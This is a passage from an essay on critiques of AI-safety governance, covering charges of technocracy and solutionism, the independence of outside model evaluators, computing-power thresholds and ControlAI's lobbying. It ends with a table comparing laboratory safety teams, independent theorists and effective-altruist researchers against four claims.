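The charge of neglecting institutions makes little sense for effective-altruist governance researchers, since they study institutions. Critics object instead that these researchers would have a small circle of experts govern AI, using technical instruments and with little involvement from the public. This amounts to a charge of technocracy, or rule by specialists, and Pi's warning about closed circles of experts is one version of it.

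Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examine online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. Members of the community then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence the wider debate about AI.

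This could go wrong if, for example, a student reads a forecast on a forum, takes advice from a careers organisation that trusts the forecast, wins a prize for a paper that builds on it, and ends up advising a minister. Several people would have checked her work along the way, but all of them would have started from the same forecast.

Ahmed and colleagues' account explains how a mistaken belief could survive in such a community, but it doesn't show which beliefs are mistaken. Physicists also train, fund and review one another, but an experiment can prove them all wrong, whereas critics can't check a forecast of human extinction until it is too late. Outsiders are therefore more valuable in AI safety than in most fields. The complaint that the summit was an echo chamber was a smaller version of the same worry.

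The three groups also overlap. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gave feedback on Favaro and Clark's essay for Anthropic. Amodei thanks Allan Dafoe for comments on *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and later joined Google DeepMind. But Amodei also thanks the political writer Matt Yglesias and several people from foreign policy, so not all of his feedback came from these groups.

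Outside evaluation shows why the overlap matters. Byrnes cited METR, which tests AI models, as a sign that the field takes institutions seriously, and Amodei named it in September as the kind of organisation that should have staff inside AI companies. Karpf doubts that such staff could act as a check. He expects that if they work beside Anthropic's employees on the same data for a fifth of the pay, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If their pay matches, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to that between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. He argues that inspectors inside banks can be effective because the government requires banks to have them.

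Amodei's November plan answers part of Karpf's complaint, since it would require evaluators by law and model them on bank supervision. The plan alone wouldn't remove evaluators' temptation to take jobs at the companies they inspect. A levy on AI companies could pay evaluators well without letting any company choose them, and a rule could make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. Both remedies are institutional, so Karpf is complaining that the field has designed an institution badly and asking for a better one.

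The objection to technical instruments comes closer to the charge of solutionism. Many governance proposals depend on a number, such as the amount of computing power that triggers mandatory testing. OpenAI would measure progress towards its limits with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The score may track a model's general ability, but it doesn't measure who controls the model or what they want it for. Treating it as a measure of danger would fall into what Selbst and colleagues call the formalism trap, in which a mathematical definition replaces a contested idea.

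Using a number is not a mistake in itself. A speed limit is also a crude number, since 50 kilometres an hour can be safe on one street and deadly on another. It works because people can see what it is for, argue about it and get their council to change it. A computing-power threshold could work the same way if legislators set and revised it. It would become solutionist if the experts who chose it forgot the harms it doesn't capture, as the Dutch government forgot the overworked health staff its app was supposed to relieve.

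Gabriel Alfour has attacked the policy organisations from a position much closer to their own. He designed a lobbying plan for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *The Spectre Haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians have never heard about superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In his view, policy organisations act as though the hard part were persuading them, so they guard their respectability and avoid subjects they expect politicians to find too strange. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction. The group briefed British lawmakers about it anyway, and more than a hundred have supported its campaign for binding regulation.

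This is good evidence that the experts were too timid about what politicians would listen to, but weaker evidence that their own approach fails, because a legislator risks much less by supporting a campaign than by voting for a law the government opposes. The cautious organisations may also have made the subject respectable enough for ControlAI to get its meetings.

Ahmed and colleagues worry about the influence of the community's beliefs on policy, while Alfour complains that the community's policy experts keep those beliefs from the politicians who most need to hear them. Both can be right, though they seem opposed. Advisers could persuade a ministry to test AI models for dangerous abilities without ever telling its elected head that they fear human extinction. The policy might be excellent, but voters would have had no chance to judge the reason for it.

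None of this is technical solutionism in the narrow sense, because a treaty is a political remedy even if ten experts draft it in private. Critics could appeal to Morozov's broader idea, since he also objects to how solutionists define problems, and a closed circle can define them the same way when it decides which AI risks count. But by that standard every committee of specialists is solutionist, and the word no longer has much to do with technology. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A field that neglects institutions needs more people who understand law and politics. If a closed circle runs the field's institutions, hiring such people may not fix that, and the field would do better to hold public hearings and fund people who disagree with it.

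The ordinary priority claim applies more to the funders than to the researchers, because Coefficient Giving has to choose between technical and institutional projects, and its largest 2026 grants lean towards technical ones. On sequencing, according to the summit memos, dangerous uses of aligned AI may matter as much as alignment. People who believe that have a reason to want institutions that last after the technical problem is solved, though some of the policies they support may still be stopgaps.

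### The three groups against the four claims

| Group | Denial | Sufficiency | Priority | Sequencing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory safety teams | Doesn't fit. Hundreds of employees, including leading safety researchers, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. | Doesn't fit Amodei, who fears weapons that obey unlawful orders, or Google DeepMind's researchers, who recognise structural risks. Safe Superintelligence comes closest. | Plausible for the companies, whose research concentrates on alignment and testing, but nobody has compared the budgets. Weak for individual staff. | Fits OpenAI's proposed limits and Amodei's September essay. His plan for a regulator that can block training counts against it. |
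| Independent theorists | Doesn't fit. MIRI campaigns for an international halt, and Byrnes discusses governance in public. | Fits Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. Critch and Grietzer reject it. | No longer fits MIRI, which put policy ahead of research in 2024. Unproven for those still working on alignment. | Largely fits MIRI, whose halt would end once AI was aligned and secure. Doesn't fit Critch or Grietzer. |
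| Effective-altruist governance researchers | Doesn't fit. Institutions are their subject. | Mostly doesn't fit. Leaders at the summit wanted more work on people who use AI to seize power. | Doesn't fit the researchers. Open for funders, since Coefficient Giving's largest grants lean technical. | Fits some stopgap policies. The summit memos on the dangers of aligned AI count against it. |
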